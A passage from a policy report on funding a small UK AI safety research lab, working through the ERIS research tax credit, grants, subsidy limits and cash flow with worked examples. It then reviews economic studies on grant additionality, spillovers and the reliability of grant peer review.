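The UK credit also depends on how the lab organises its research. In each row below, the lab spends £750,000 on research and £250,000 on other things.

| How the lab spends the £750,000 | Qualifying expenditure | ERIS credit |
|---|---|---|
| Six employees and £200,000 of computing | £750,000 | £202,275 |
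| One employee and £658,000 of computing, exempt from the payroll-tax cap | £750,000 | £202,275 |
| The same, but not exempt | £750,000 | About £118,600 |
| Three employees, £275,000 of UK contractors and £200,000 of computing | £653,750 | £176,316 |
| The same, but with the contractors in California | £475,000 | £128,108 |
| One employee, £458,000 of Californian contractors and £200,000 of computing | £291,667 | Nothing |

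A lab with one employee and a large computing bill should first check whether it qualifies for the exemption. The exemption probably applies if that employee designs and runs the experiments, but it does not apply if unpaid founders or contractors do most of the work, and the lab then loses about £84,000.

Replacing three employees with British contractors at the same price costs the lab about £26,000 in credit, because only 65 per cent of a contractor's fee counts towards the credit. If the contractors work in California, the lab loses about £74,000. A Californian contractor would have to cost roughly a quarter less than a UK employee to make up for the lost credit, but specialists near San Francisco rarely cost less at all.

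The last row shows that a small shortfall in qualifying expenditure can remove the whole credit. Costs that the lab cannot claim also don't count as research in the intensity test, so when five of the six researchers are overseas contractors, the lab's research share drops to 29 per cent, which is below the threshold. If the lab is still preparing to trade, it then gets no credit, unless a successful claim the year before gives it a year of grace. If about £8,300 of its other spending had been qualifying expenditure instead, it would have received nearly £81,000.

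Hiring people abroad as employees avoids the restriction on contractors, but it may create a branch that is taxable in the other country. A foreign office can count as a branch, and sometimes so can a single employee with authority to sign contracts. HMRC does not allow claims for spending that belongs to a foreign branch whose profits are exempt from UK tax. Companies have so far been able to choose whether to use that exemption, but BDO reports that it will be mandatory for accounting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2027. If three of the lab's researchers worked from a Californian office that counted as a branch, the lab would lose the credit on their £275,000 of pay and end up with £128,108, the same as if it had used contractors. A researcher who works from home and signs nothing on the company's behalf is less likely to create a branch, but the lab should take advice in both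 countries before hiring.

Companies registered in Northern Ireland may claim for overseas contractors under ERIS, within subsidy limits. Registering in Belfast could be worth tens of thousands of pounds to a lab that needs Californian testers every year. The lab would have to follow separate rules and should check how much subsidy it has already received.

The other countries also limit claims for contractors. Canada counts 80 per cent of an unconnected contractor's fee and Germany 70 per cent, while the US counts 65 per cent in most cases. The US excludes all research done abroad, even by the company's own staff. Canada counts some pay for staff working abroad, up to a tenth of the company's Canadian research salaries. Australia will pay for overseas work only if the company gets approval in advance and shows that the work cannot be done in Australia.

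Heavy spending on computing changes the ranking of countries more than spending on contractors does. With one employee and £658,000 of computing, the lab would still get £326,250 in Australia. In Canada, it could get as much as £262,500 if the tax authority accepted the whole computing bill, but only about £42,000 under the simpler method. Germany would pay £38,500, because its only allowance for rented computing is the flat 20 per cent on wages. In the US, the credit would rise to about £73,600, but the lab would need more than 12 years to use it because it would owe only £5,900 a year in payroll taxes.

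## Combining sources and covering the wait for payment

In the UK, a company can now claim a research tax credit on work that a grant has paid for. The US, Canada and Australia each take back some of the benefit when a company has both, as the UK did until April 2024. Even a company that has both usually has to spend the money before the grant or credit arrives.

### Grants and the UK credit

ERIS has no restriction on subsidised spending, according to HMRC's manual. Under HMRC's *Draft guidance (updated)* (2024), a company that receives a donation or loan without promising services in return may be able to claim for research it then does, even though someone else funded the work. On this basis, a government grant or a foundation's gift does not reduce the example lab's qualifying expenditure of £750,000.

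The relief for small companies that ERIS replaced was much stricter. Under HMRC's *CIRD81650*, a company lost that relief on a whole project if the project received a notified State aid (a subsidy approved by the European Commission). With any other grant, or money from a private funder, it lost the relief only on the spending that the money covered. The company could usually claim the less generous expenditure credit on the spending that no longer qualified. If the example lab had been trading in the last year of the old rules, a £300,000 grant would have cut its credit from £202,275 to about £166,000. A notified State aid covering all its research would have cut it to £112,500.

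The old rules still apply to accounting periods that began before April 2024. A company whose financial year started in January 2024 has until the end of December 2026 to claim for it, provided it sent any required notification.

Many disputes under those rules involved companies that did research while working for a customer. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Quinn London Limited v Revenue Customs* (2021), HMRC argued that a building company's research was subsidised because the company did it during a project for a paying client. The tribunal disagreed. It again sided with the company in *Stage One Creative Services Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), finding that the spending was neither subsidised nor contracted out. HMRC then revised its guidance to reflect *Stage One* and a similar case, according to ICAEW's *HMRC updates its R&D guidance on subcontracting and subsidies* (2025).

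The tax rules now allow a grant and a credit to overlap, but a funder could still object. The example lab should ask whether it must declare an expected tax credit to AISI as other funding, and get the answer in writing.

### When a customer pays for the research

Contracts can affect the UK credit more than grants do. Under Part 13 of the Corporation Tax Act 2009, a customer contracts out research if the work it orders includes research and the customer "intended or contemplated" research of that sort when it signed. The customer can then claim the credit, and the company doing the work generally can't. HMRC considers that the customer must understand and specify the research, and that realising some research will be necessary isn't enough.

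An example in HMRC's *CIRD162100* resembles the business of testing AI models. A car maker hires a test house to run routine tests on a new vehicle. The test house finds that its methods aren't accurate enough and decides to develop better ones, which it expects to use for other customers too. The test house can claim for developing the methods, but not for the test runs that the car maker ordered. If the contract had required the new methods, the car maker would have been entitled to claim for them instead.

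The example lab would be in the same position if a UK developer ordered one of its existing evaluations and the lab chose to build a better one. But if the developer's researchers specified a new evaluation, and the lab's qualifying expenditure on it was £200,000, the lab would lose £53,940 of credit. The lab should know which kind of contract it is signing before it sets a price.

The lab can still claim if its customer is outside UK corporation tax. HMRC gives the example of a UK research organisation that runs drug trials for overseas companies, and the same reasoning should cover tests for an American AI developer. A company that works directly for a UK government department can also claim. If the department hires a commercial contractor that then hires the lab, the lab might not be able to claim unless the contractor only handles procurement. PwC's *Corporate* (2026) calls contracted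 research complex and recommends specialist advice.

### The same grant in the US, Canada and Australia

In the table, the example lab receives a £300,000 government grant and spends all of it on qualifying research. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier comparison of countries.

| Country | Credit without the grant | Credit with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| UK, ERIS | £202,275 | £202,275, or £195,025 if the lab is already trading |
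| US | £66,500 | £36,500 |
| Canada | £262,500 | £157,500 |
| Australia | £326,250 | £258,250 after tax |

The US credit excludes research to the extent that another person or a government funds it. A company that keeps substantial rights in the results must leave out spending equal to the funder's payment, while one that keeps no such rights can't claim for any of that research. A payment that depends on the research succeeding does not count as funding, because the company bears the risk of failure. The example lab would lose £30,000 of credit, but this might make little difference at first, since it could use only about £35,600 a year against its payroll taxes anyway.

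Canada deducts government assistance from the spending on which it calculates the credit. A £300,000 grant therefore reduces the lab's credit by £105,000, for a net gain of £195,000. Private grants for the research, including those from foundations, can also reduce the credit.

Australia lets the company claim its full offset but then adds an amount to its taxable income. The tax on that amount takes back the offset's extra value over an ordinary deduction, which for the example lab is 18.5 per cent of the £300,000, or £55,500. The lab also owes £12,500 in tax because the grant counts as income and exceeds the £250,000 of costs it can deduct. It still ends up with more public money than in any of the other three countries.

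### The £315,000 ceiling

UK subsidy law limits how often the example lab can receive such a grant. A public body can give an enterprise a small subsidy without assessing its effects in detail, under a rule called minimal financial assistance. An enterprise can receive up to £315,000 of these subsidies from all public bodies combined over the current fiscal year and the two before it. A £300,000 grant leaves the lab £15,000 of that limit. If the lab signed the agreement in January 2027, the grant would count towards the limit until the end of March 2029.

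Subsidy control exists to protect competitors. A university that does fundamental research and sells nothing has no competitors that a subsidy could harm, so it does not count as an enterprise for that work and the subsidy ceiling does not apply. Most charities are exempt for the same reason, though one that also sells model evaluations might have to apply the ceiling to its evaluation work and keep separate accounts for it.

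The example lab has not sold anything yet, so it could argue that it isn't an enterprise either. A funder may not want to rely on that argument when the lab's business plan is to sell a monitoring tool. The law allows larger subsidies if the public body assesses them against a set of principles, but AISI's warning to applicants suggests that it may not use that route. AISI described the limit as applying to grants, so the tax credit probably doesn't count towards it.

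EU State aid rules further limit ERIS in Northern Ireland. HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026) put the cap at €300,000 over three years for most businesses. Only the difference between ERIS and the merged credit counts towards it. For a trading version of the example lab, that difference is £80,775 a year, or about £242,000 over three years, which is most of the cap. A company that doesn't trade in goods or electricity can opt out of these rules, but it then loses the right to claim for overseas contractors, which was the main reason to register in Belfast.

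### What the £300,000 grant leaves to raise

A grant that pays a trading company's running costs normally counts as trading income. If the example lab were trading, the grant would reduce its ordinary loss from £1,000,000 to £700,000. The extra deduction of £645,000 would bring the loss to £1,345,000, giving a credit of £195,025 at 14.5 per cent. The grant would therefore reduce the lab's credit by only £7,250.

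Because the lab is still preparing to trade, its loss is set by law at 186 per cent of its qualifying expenditure, with or without a grant, so its credit should stay at £202,275. But its accountant should check how HMRC will tax the grant. If HMRC treated the grant as taxable income of some other kind, the lab would have to set the loss against that income first, and the credit could fall to £158,775.

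| | Company preparing to trade | Trading company | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual costs | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Grant | £300,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Tax credit | £202,275 | £195,025 | None |
| Public money in total | £502,275 | £495,025 | £300,000 |
| Left to raise | £497,725 | £504,975 | £700,000 |

Even with both grants and tax credits, the company has to find about half its budget elsewhere. The charity has to find 70 per cent. Gift Aid adds 25p to each pound that a UK taxpayer gives, so £560,000 from such donors would cover the charity's gap. Donations from foundations and foreign donors, who supply most of the money in this field, don't qualify for Gift Aid.

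### Eighteen months of cash

The next table covers the company that is preparing to trade. It starts on 1 January with an empty bank account and spends £83,333 a month. In the first year it claims a grant of £25,000 a month, and each payment arrives two months after the month it covers. Donors and investors supply the remaining £497,725 in equal monthly amounts. The grant ends after the first year, and in the second year they also replace that money.

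The lab files its accounts and tax claim at the end of March. HMRC aims to process 85 per cent of claims within 40 days and told its forum it had met this target every month of 2025–26, so the table assumes the credit arrives in May.

| Month | Grant received | Credit received | Other money | Balance at month end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | £41,477 | −£41,856 |
| February | – | – | £41,477 | −£83,713 |
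| March | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£100,569 |
| April | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£117,425 |
| May | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£134,281 |
| June | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£151,138 |
| July | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£167,994 |
| August | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£184,850 |
| September | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£201,706 |
| October | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£218,563 |
| November | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£235,419 |
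| December | £25,000 | – | £41,477 | −£252,275 |
| January | £25,000 | – | £66,477 | −£244,131 |
| February | £25,000 | – | £66,477 | −£235,988 |
| March | – | – | £66,477 | −£252,844 |
| **April** | – | – | £66,477 | **−£269,700** |
| May | – | £202,275 | £66,477 | −£84,281 |
| June | – | – | £66,477 | −£101,138 |

The lab's balance is lowest at the end of April in the second year, at −£269,700. Although the lab's funding covers its whole budget, it needs about £270,000 in the bank at the start to avoid running out. By that April the grant has arrived in full, and the shortfall consists entirely of unpaid tax credit: £202,275 from the first year and £67,425 built up since. If nothing else changes, the balance falls to the same level every April.

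A charity with the same grant has a much smaller timing problem. If its donors supply £700,000 in equal monthly amounts, its shortfall never exceeds the £50,000 of grant it is waiting for. The tax credit reduces what the company has to raise by about £200,000 a year, but increases the cash it needs to hold by about £220,000.

### Ways to cover the shortfall

This comparison uses invented terms. Savings earn 4 per cent a year. A specialist lender advances 80 per cent of the tax credit in quarterly instalments as the lab does the research. It charges 1.5 per cent a month plus a 3 per cent fee.

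| Method | Cash the lab must still have at the start | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Advance grant payment of £50,000 | £269,700 | None |
| Its own reserves | £269,700 | About £9,600 in lost interest by the end of April |
| Interest-free loan from a foundation | None | None, apart from the time spent arranging it |
| Loan against the credit | About £114,000 | About £27,900 |

If AISI made one of its exceptional advance payments, £50,000 would cover the charity's whole shortfall. The same payment would get the company through January but not February. It wouldn't help with the company's low point in April of the second year, because the lab would have received the full grant by then anyway.

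**Reserves and foundation money.** A foundation could lend the lab £269,700 without interest, but the lab could not repay it all when the credit arrives in May because it would already be waiting for the next one. A permanent grant of the same amount would suit the lab better. It would be an unusually good use of a donor's money because it would let the lab collect about £200,000 a year from the state for as long as it qualified. The donor would have to accept that the grant would mostly sit in a bank account and would not pay for any particular piece of research.

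On the invented terms, the lab would borrow £161,820 against the tax credit in four instalments and repay it in May. Interest and fees would come to about 14 per cent of the credit, and neither the grant nor the credit would cover them. The lab would still need about £114,000 of its own money, provided it kept borrowing against the next year's credit. If it waited until the end of December to borrow, interest and fees would fall to about £17,000, but it would need £235,000 of its own to get through November.

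A lender can't take ownership of the credit as security. Assignments of research credits made since 22 November 2023 are void, according to HMRC's *CIRD81805*, and for claims since April 2024 HMRC generally pays only the company itself. So lenders have to rely on other security, such as a charge over the company's assets or a director's personal guarantee. A lab with a DSIT grant also needs the department's consent before it borrows in connection with that grant.

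The lab could also shorten the wait. If it filed its claim by the end of January and HMRC paid in March, the lowest balance would be −£252,275, in December. After its first set of accounts, it could close its books every six months instead of every twelve and make two smaller claims a year. Its lowest balance in a normal year would then be about −£169,000. The second set of accounts and second claim would probably cost less than the loan.

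Paying bills late is a poor way to save cash, because the lab can't claim for research costs it hasn't paid, and HMRC can hold back the credit until the lab has paid its payroll taxes for the year.

### If HMRC challenges the claim

HMRC does not have to pay an ERIS credit until it finishes any inquiry into the tax return, though it can make a provisional payment. If the lab's case waits four months for HMRC's software specialists and the credit arrives in September instead of May, the lowest balance becomes −£337,125 and the loan costs another £9,700 in interest. If the inquiry lasts a year and HMRC doesn't pay the second claim in the meantime, the shortfall reaches about £472,000 the following April.

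A lab that runs out of money during the wait can also lose the credit, because it may no longer be a going concern. PKF Francis Clark's *Understanding intra-group transfers* (2025) explains that the government does not want to pay research credits to companies that are otherwise insolvent. The accounts must not show that the company is a going concern only because it expects the credit, so the directors need another way to pay the bills, such as a donor's written promise of funding.

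If HMRC rejects the claim altogether, the lab loses £202,275 and still owes the lender about £190,000. A foundation might write off its loan, but a commercial lender would enforce its security, which could include the lab's software or a founder's savings. A lab whose claim is doubtful should seek advance assurance from HMRC before it borrows against the credit.

The lab may have to repay a tax credit it has already received. HMRC normally has 12 months from receiving a tax return to open an inquiry, so a lab that files in March and spends its credit in May could still face an inquiry the following February. Keeping part of the first credit in reserve until the 12 months have passed would be prudent.

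## What studies show about grants and tax credits

With a £300,000 grant and a tax credit, the example lab can collect about £500,000 of public money in a year. An official who has to justify that spending needs to know its additionality, which is the research that would not have happened without it. Economists have measured additionality fairly well for companies in energy, defence and other industries. But they have mostly counted patents, sales, investment and research spending, and a group that publishes proofs may never have any patents or sales.

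### What would have happened anyway

Economists often express additionality as a ratio, the extra research spending divided by the public money. Suppose the example lab receives its credit of £202,275. If it banks the money and does only the research it had already planned, the ratio is zero. If it spends the whole credit on extra research, the ratio is one. The ratio can exceed one if, for example, the extra work persuades a donor to contribute too. A ratio below one means public money has replaced some private money, which economists call crowding out.

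Nobody can observe what the lab would have done without the credit, so evaluators need something to compare it with. Comparing teams that won a grant with teams that were rejected is misleading, because the winners may have been stronger to begin with. AISI chose 60 Alignment Project proposals out of more than 800, partly on the teams' track records. Suppose that three years later 50 of the 60 had published something useful, compared with a quarter of the rejected teams. Even if the grants achieved nothing, a panel that was good at spotting strong teams could produce that difference by choosing teams that would have published anyway.

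Evaluators can compare grant winners with unfunded firms of the same size and in the same industry. But *The long term effects of R&D subsidies on firm performance* (2022) warns that firms that apply for and win grants may still differ in ways the data don't record, such as how ambitious their founders are.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off is much fairer. Suppose a programme ranks ten proposals and can fund three. The first and tenth are probably very different, but the third may have beaten the fourth only because one reviewer was generous. Over hundreds of competitions, applicants just above the line should resemble those just below it in everything except the grant, so a later gap between them is probably the grant's effect. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It also works for tax credits when the law sets a size limit, because a firm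 just under the limit gets a better rate than a nearly identical firm just over it.

The method fails if firms can control whether they land above or below the cutoff. It also measures only the money's effect on borderline applicants, and the best applicants may need the money less or use it better.

### Early grants to energy companies

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied this method to the US Department of Energy's part of SBIR, the American grant programme for small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition. Howell (2019) describes rankings from 1995 to 2013 for two programmes, one on renewable energy and efficiency and one on fossil fuels. The first-stage award was small, about $150,000 in the later years.

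Winning a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent in the study's earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). Patents and revenue also rose, and the effects were stronger for firms that were short of money.

An award could help a firm by showing investors that government experts think well of it, or by paying for work. Howell concludes that the money mattered because it let firms build prototypes, which showed whether their technology worked. Santoleri et al. tested the two explanations more directly, using a European Union scheme that gave some good applicants a mark of quality but no grant. Firms that received only the mark did no better than firms without it.

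A government list of approved safety labs would therefore probably not help start-ups much. It might do more for non-profits, because some donors have money to give but lack the capacity to judge enough researchers.

The second-stage awards, worth up to about $1m, were much less successful, with no measurable effect beyond a small rise in patents, according to Howell's summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and many of these had already found investors, so the larger grants attracted weaker candidates. This doesn't show that small grants are always better, because a safety charity can't leave a programme for venture capital, although a strong one might leave for a large philanthropic grant.

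### Who should choose the topic

The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition at the same time in its SBIR programme. In "conventional" competitions it described the technology it wanted, and in "open" ones firms suggested what they could offer. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the two approaches by comparing narrow winners with narrow losers within each competition. The main sample covers 7,300 proposals from 3,200 firms between 2017 and 2019, according to a summary from the Cato Institute.

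Open awards led to more venture capital, more patents and more defence contracts outside SBIR. The additional contracts suggest that the military was adopting the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they made a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards. Open competitions also attracted younger firms, though this does not seem to explain the whole difference.

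A safety funder could take this as a reason to describe problems instead of methods, which is roughly what the Alignment Project did. But venture capital and defence contracts are weak measures of success for research that has no customers. The Cato summary also mentions a risk of openness for the Air Force, which is that firms interested in private markets may not deliver what the funder needs. An open safety call could similarly attract teams that want to present ordinary AI research as safety work.

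### Benefits that go to other people

The case for funding research that earns nothing rests largely on spillovers, which two studies have measured with some care.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American public research on medicine. Panels organized by scientific field score grant applications, but separate institutes, most of them concerned with particular diseases, pay for the research. Each institute funds the applications with the best scores first and continues down the list until its money runs out. Because of these rules, one research area can receive more money than another that is equally promising. The economists compared such areas and counted the patents that drug and biotechnology companies later obtained.

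An extra $10m of NIH money led to 2.3 more private patents in one version of the study and 3.1 in the version summarised by NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), or about one patent for every $3m to $4m of grants. The patents went to companies that had not received the grants. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat found no significant difference between basic and applied grants in how often they helped to generate patents. This is encouraging for theorists, though medicine has an industry used to reading academic papers and patenting what it builds on them.

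Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, also studied the Department of Energy's small-business grants. Some US states automatically top up federal awards to local firms. According to the National Academies, these top-ups give some technologies more money than others for reasons unrelated to the quality of the proposals. Myers and Lanahan used the text of the grants to match them to patent classes, then counted everyone's patents in those classes, without needing a citation or other record linking a patent to a grant.

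For every patent that grant recipients produced, others produced three more. About 60 per cent of these spillovers stayed in the US, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted. If all the patents were equally valuable, recipients captured about a quarter of the benefit, and an evaluation that counted only their patents would have missed the rest. Cohen et al. (2026) likewise conclude that the department's awards can stimulate innovation by other firms, but they stress that the role of SBIR varies from agency to agency.

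### What tax credits do to research spending

The best British evidence comes from a 2008 change that raised the asset limit for small companies' more generous research tax relief from €43m to €86m. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023). They used each company's assets in 2007, so companies could not have adjusted their size in response. Research spending roughly doubled in the companies that gained access, and their patents rose by about 60 per cent. Companies working on similar technologies also patented more.

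The rise in patents matters because accounting changes alone could have raised reported spending. However, a company with nearly €86m in assets is very different from a group of six researchers with no sales.

Canada's credit is more relevant to the example lab because it pays cash to small companies that owe no tax. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) studied a 2004 change that let slightly more profitable companies claim the full credit. Research spending by the companies that benefited rose by 17 per cent compared with other small companies, and the effect was larger for those that received the credit as a refund. This supports the case for refundable credits, although any company affected by the change must have had taxable profits at some point, and the example lab never has.

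The latest official UK impact study is HMRC's 2020 *Evaluation of the research and development expenditure credit*. It covers the credit that the merged scheme developed from, and estimates that each £1 of credit led companies to invest an extra £2.40 to £2.70 in research. HMRC notes that this ratio is higher than the one for the separate small-company scheme, which ERIS replaced. The study counts only extra spending by companies that already claimed, so it excludes spillovers and spending by companies that started research because of the credit.

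Nobody seems to have evaluated ERIS itself. HMRC's July 2026 list of research projects includes one in which interviewers ask current and former claimants of research relief about the 2023 changes and advance assurance. These interviews could explain why small companies stop claiming, but they can't show how much research the credit causes.

### Credits for development, grants for research

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has compared tax credits with grants on a larger scale. Its microBeRD project runs the same analysis separately on company records in each of about 20 countries, because national tax and statistics offices usually can't share those records. The project's 2020 report, *The Effects of R&D Tax Incentives and Their Role in the Innovation Policy Mix*, found that an extra unit of tax support led on average to about 1.4 units of research spending. Grants and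 other direct support had a similar-sized effect.

Tax credits mostly increased experimental development, the late stage in which a company turns knowledge into a product, while direct support did more for basic and applied research. This evidence is weaker than a cut-off study would provide, because governments may give grants to companies that already do more basic research.

There is reason to expect this pattern, however, because a company that claims a credit still chooses its own projects and will choose the ones that pay. In the earlier example, a firm could capture only £100,000 of benefit from a £200,000 test. Under ERIS, if the whole cost qualifies, the credit cuts the firm's own cost to about £146,000. The firm would still lose £46,000, so it won't run the test if it cares only about profit. If it could capture £150,000, the credit would make the test worthwhile. The credit therefore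 helps projects that were already close to paying for themselves, whereas a grant can pay the whole cost of a project that earns nothing.

A safety lab may run an unprofitable test because it cares about the result. For such a lab, a tax credit works more like core funding, and the OECD's averages for ordinary companies are probably a poor guide to how it would spend the money.

### Relabelling, error and fraud

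A tax credit also gives companies a reason to label ordinary spending as research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a policy that gave a much lower tax rate to companies whose research spending reached a set share of sales. Many companies reported research spending just above the required share, and their other administrative costs fell abruptly at the same point, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those costs as research. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research. Even so, they found real increases in research and thought that modest spillovers would justify the policy.

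The 30 per cent threshold in ERIS creates a similar temptation. Moving £8,300 of costs into research was worth nearly £81,000 to the lab that relied on Californian contractors. A lab can do that honestly by changing its plans, or dishonestly by relabelling other costs as research.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, first estimated that £338m was lost to error and fraud in 2020–21, but raised the estimate to £1.13bn after opening inquiries into a random sample of claims, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). In the small-company scheme, 24.4 per cent of the money was lost. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn* (2024) reports that half of that year's claims contained some error and that HMRC judged about a tenth of claims to be fraudulent.

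Losses to error and fraud in UK R&D tax relief have fallen. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) puts them at £1.34bn, or 17.6 per cent of the relief, for 2021–22. The National Audit Office's *HMRC accounts 2024-25* puts them at £759m, or 9.9 per cent, for 2022–23. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the latest estimate based on inquiries, £493m or 6.4 per cent for 2023–24, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 11.1 per cent. The small-company scheme still lost 11.1 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change from the year before.

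HMRC's illustrative estimate of error and fraud for 2025–26 is £475m, or 5.3 per cent of all research relief. For Enhanced R&D Intensive Support (ERIS), it uses 11 per cent, or £131m, but it has not yet measured error and fraud under the new scheme. The head of the National Audit Office still considered the overall losses serious enough to qualify his opinion on HMRC's accounts.

The checks that reduced these losses may also have deterred valid claims. HMRC reports that the number of claims fell by 26 per cent to 46,950 in 2023–24. Many of the missing claims were probably invalid, but the forms and the risk of an inquiry may have put off some small companies doing real research. The official estimates of error count only money that HMRC should not have paid, so they don't show how many valid claims it never received.

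These losses also weaken some of the evidence on additionality. The 2020 evaluation used the spending that companies reported to HMRC, so any costs relabelled as R&D could make the credit look more effective than it was. Studies that also find an increase in patents are less vulnerable to this problem.

### How much of this applies to safety research

The finding that early funding helps firms that are short of money probably applies to a start-up with a monitoring tool, which also needs a prototype to convince investors. A first grant or refundable credit could pay for the prototype, and an evaluator could later check whether the company found customers and investors.

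The same measures would be useless or even harmful for a group that never intends to sell anything. An official who judged the group by the venture capital it raised would score it at zero, whatever it had proved, and would give it a reason to drop the proof and build a product. The studies of spillovers are more relevant because they measure benefits to people who received no grant. They support the general claim that public research can be worth far more than its recipients capture. The ratio of three outside patents to one cannot be applied here, though, because an AI developer can adopt a published safety method without patenting it or telling anyone.

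Evaluators can measure additional research spending when the research produces no patents, but spending is a poor guide to the value of AI safety research. Even a perfectly measured ratio of $1.40 in additional spending per dollar of public support would not show whether the extra research made AI safer.

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, 2011) measures the effect of public grants on publications, which AI safety researchers also produce. It compares NIH applicants just above and just below the funding line. A grant worth about $1.7m led to only one extra publication over the next five years, a rise of about 7 per cent, probably because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The same could happen in AI safety, where private funding is growing quickly. A government might add very little by funding excellent research that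 a foundation would otherwise have paid for. Government money is more likely to make a difference for capable groups that the large private funders don't know or won't consider.

No causal evaluation of an AI safety grant programme, public or private, appears to exist. The closest may be Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), an informal review of a private fund that supports AI safety and related causes. Sempere looked up what the recipients had done and judged whether they had met expectations. He did not compare them with applicants the fund had rejected, so his review could not show what difference the grants made.

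AISI could start a better evaluation with the Alignment Project, because it has 41 shortlisted applicants who received no grant. In a few years, AISI could ask them whether they did the research anyway and who paid for it. But one round is too small to detect anything but a large effect. If half the unfunded teams eventually produced a useful result, even a comparison of all 60 winners with all 41 losers would reliably detect an effect only if the winners' success rate were about 28 percentage points higher. Five rounds of the same size would reduce that to about 13 points, but a fair comparison would have to focus on teams near the cut-off, which would leave far fewer to compare. AISI would also need a way to judge which results were useful without relying on patents or sales.

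## Selecting and evaluating research that has no market test

Without sales to go by, a funder of safety research has to guess which projects deserve money and later decide whether they were any good.

The best outcome of safety research is often the absence of an accident. Suppose a type of accident has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, and a new method of oversight halves that chance. The chance of five years without an accident then rises from about 95 per cent to about 97.5 per cent. An official would therefore learn almost nothing about the method from five years without an accident, even though it halved the risk.

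A negative result can be worth as much as a positive one, but it is easy to overlook. If the two mathematicians from the earlier grant example proved that debate doesn't work, a funder that counts only positive results would record that their £101,000 grant produced nothing, even if the proof saved five labs from spending £200,000 each on experiments.

Specialists also disagree about which approaches could work. Some expect interpretability to show whether a model is deceiving its users, while others expect cheaper tests of its behaviour to do this better. Panels drawn from the two camps would rank the same proposals quite differently.

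### How far reviewers agree

Most public research funders ask experts to score proposals. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) gave 25 applications to 43 reviewers, following the NIH's own procedure. The reviewers showed no agreement about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

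However, all 25 applications had already won funding. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals, which shrinks when every proposal is good. Across the full range of NIH applications, reliability was above 0.6 for the average score of about three reviewers but only 0.34 for a single reviewer, where 1 would be perfect.

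*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found similar average reliabilities, between 0.50 and 0.65. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the disagreement, so correcting for them wouldn't reduce it much. Reviewers picked for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Replacing generalists with alignment specialists might therefore give a safety funder better-informed reviews, but probably not closer agreement.

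Reviewers agree more easily on what to reject than on what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones.

Reviewers also mark down risk. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* asked reviewers to score invented project summaries on a scale where 1 is best. The standard version averaged 1.95. A version with a riskier approach averaged 3.49, and its scores varied more. Much alignment theory would look similarly risky to reviewers, because nobody has used its methods on the problem before.

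### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, but NIH reviewers' scores were linked to what the research later produced. Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants with their later results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. The link held between applicants with similar track records, which suggests that reviewers were judging the proposals as well as the applicants.

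*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Li and Agha had included many older grants with scores that would not win money today. The reanalysis kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 per cent, the range in which the NIH now makes its decisions. Within that range, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in output. If the NIH could have funded only half of these grants and had chosen by score, a project from the more-cited half would have had a 58 per cent chance of selection, compared with 50 per cent under random selection. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

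The two results are compatible. Scores seem to identify the best 2 per cent and the clearly weaker applications, but are almost no help in ranking the large group in between, where most funders set the cutoff for funding.

Neither analysis can show what rejected applicants would have achieved. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that the few grants funded with slightly worse scores were not typical of others in that range. NIH institutes had also often asked applicants to fix problems after the review, so the project that produced the citations often differed slightly from the one reviewers had scored.

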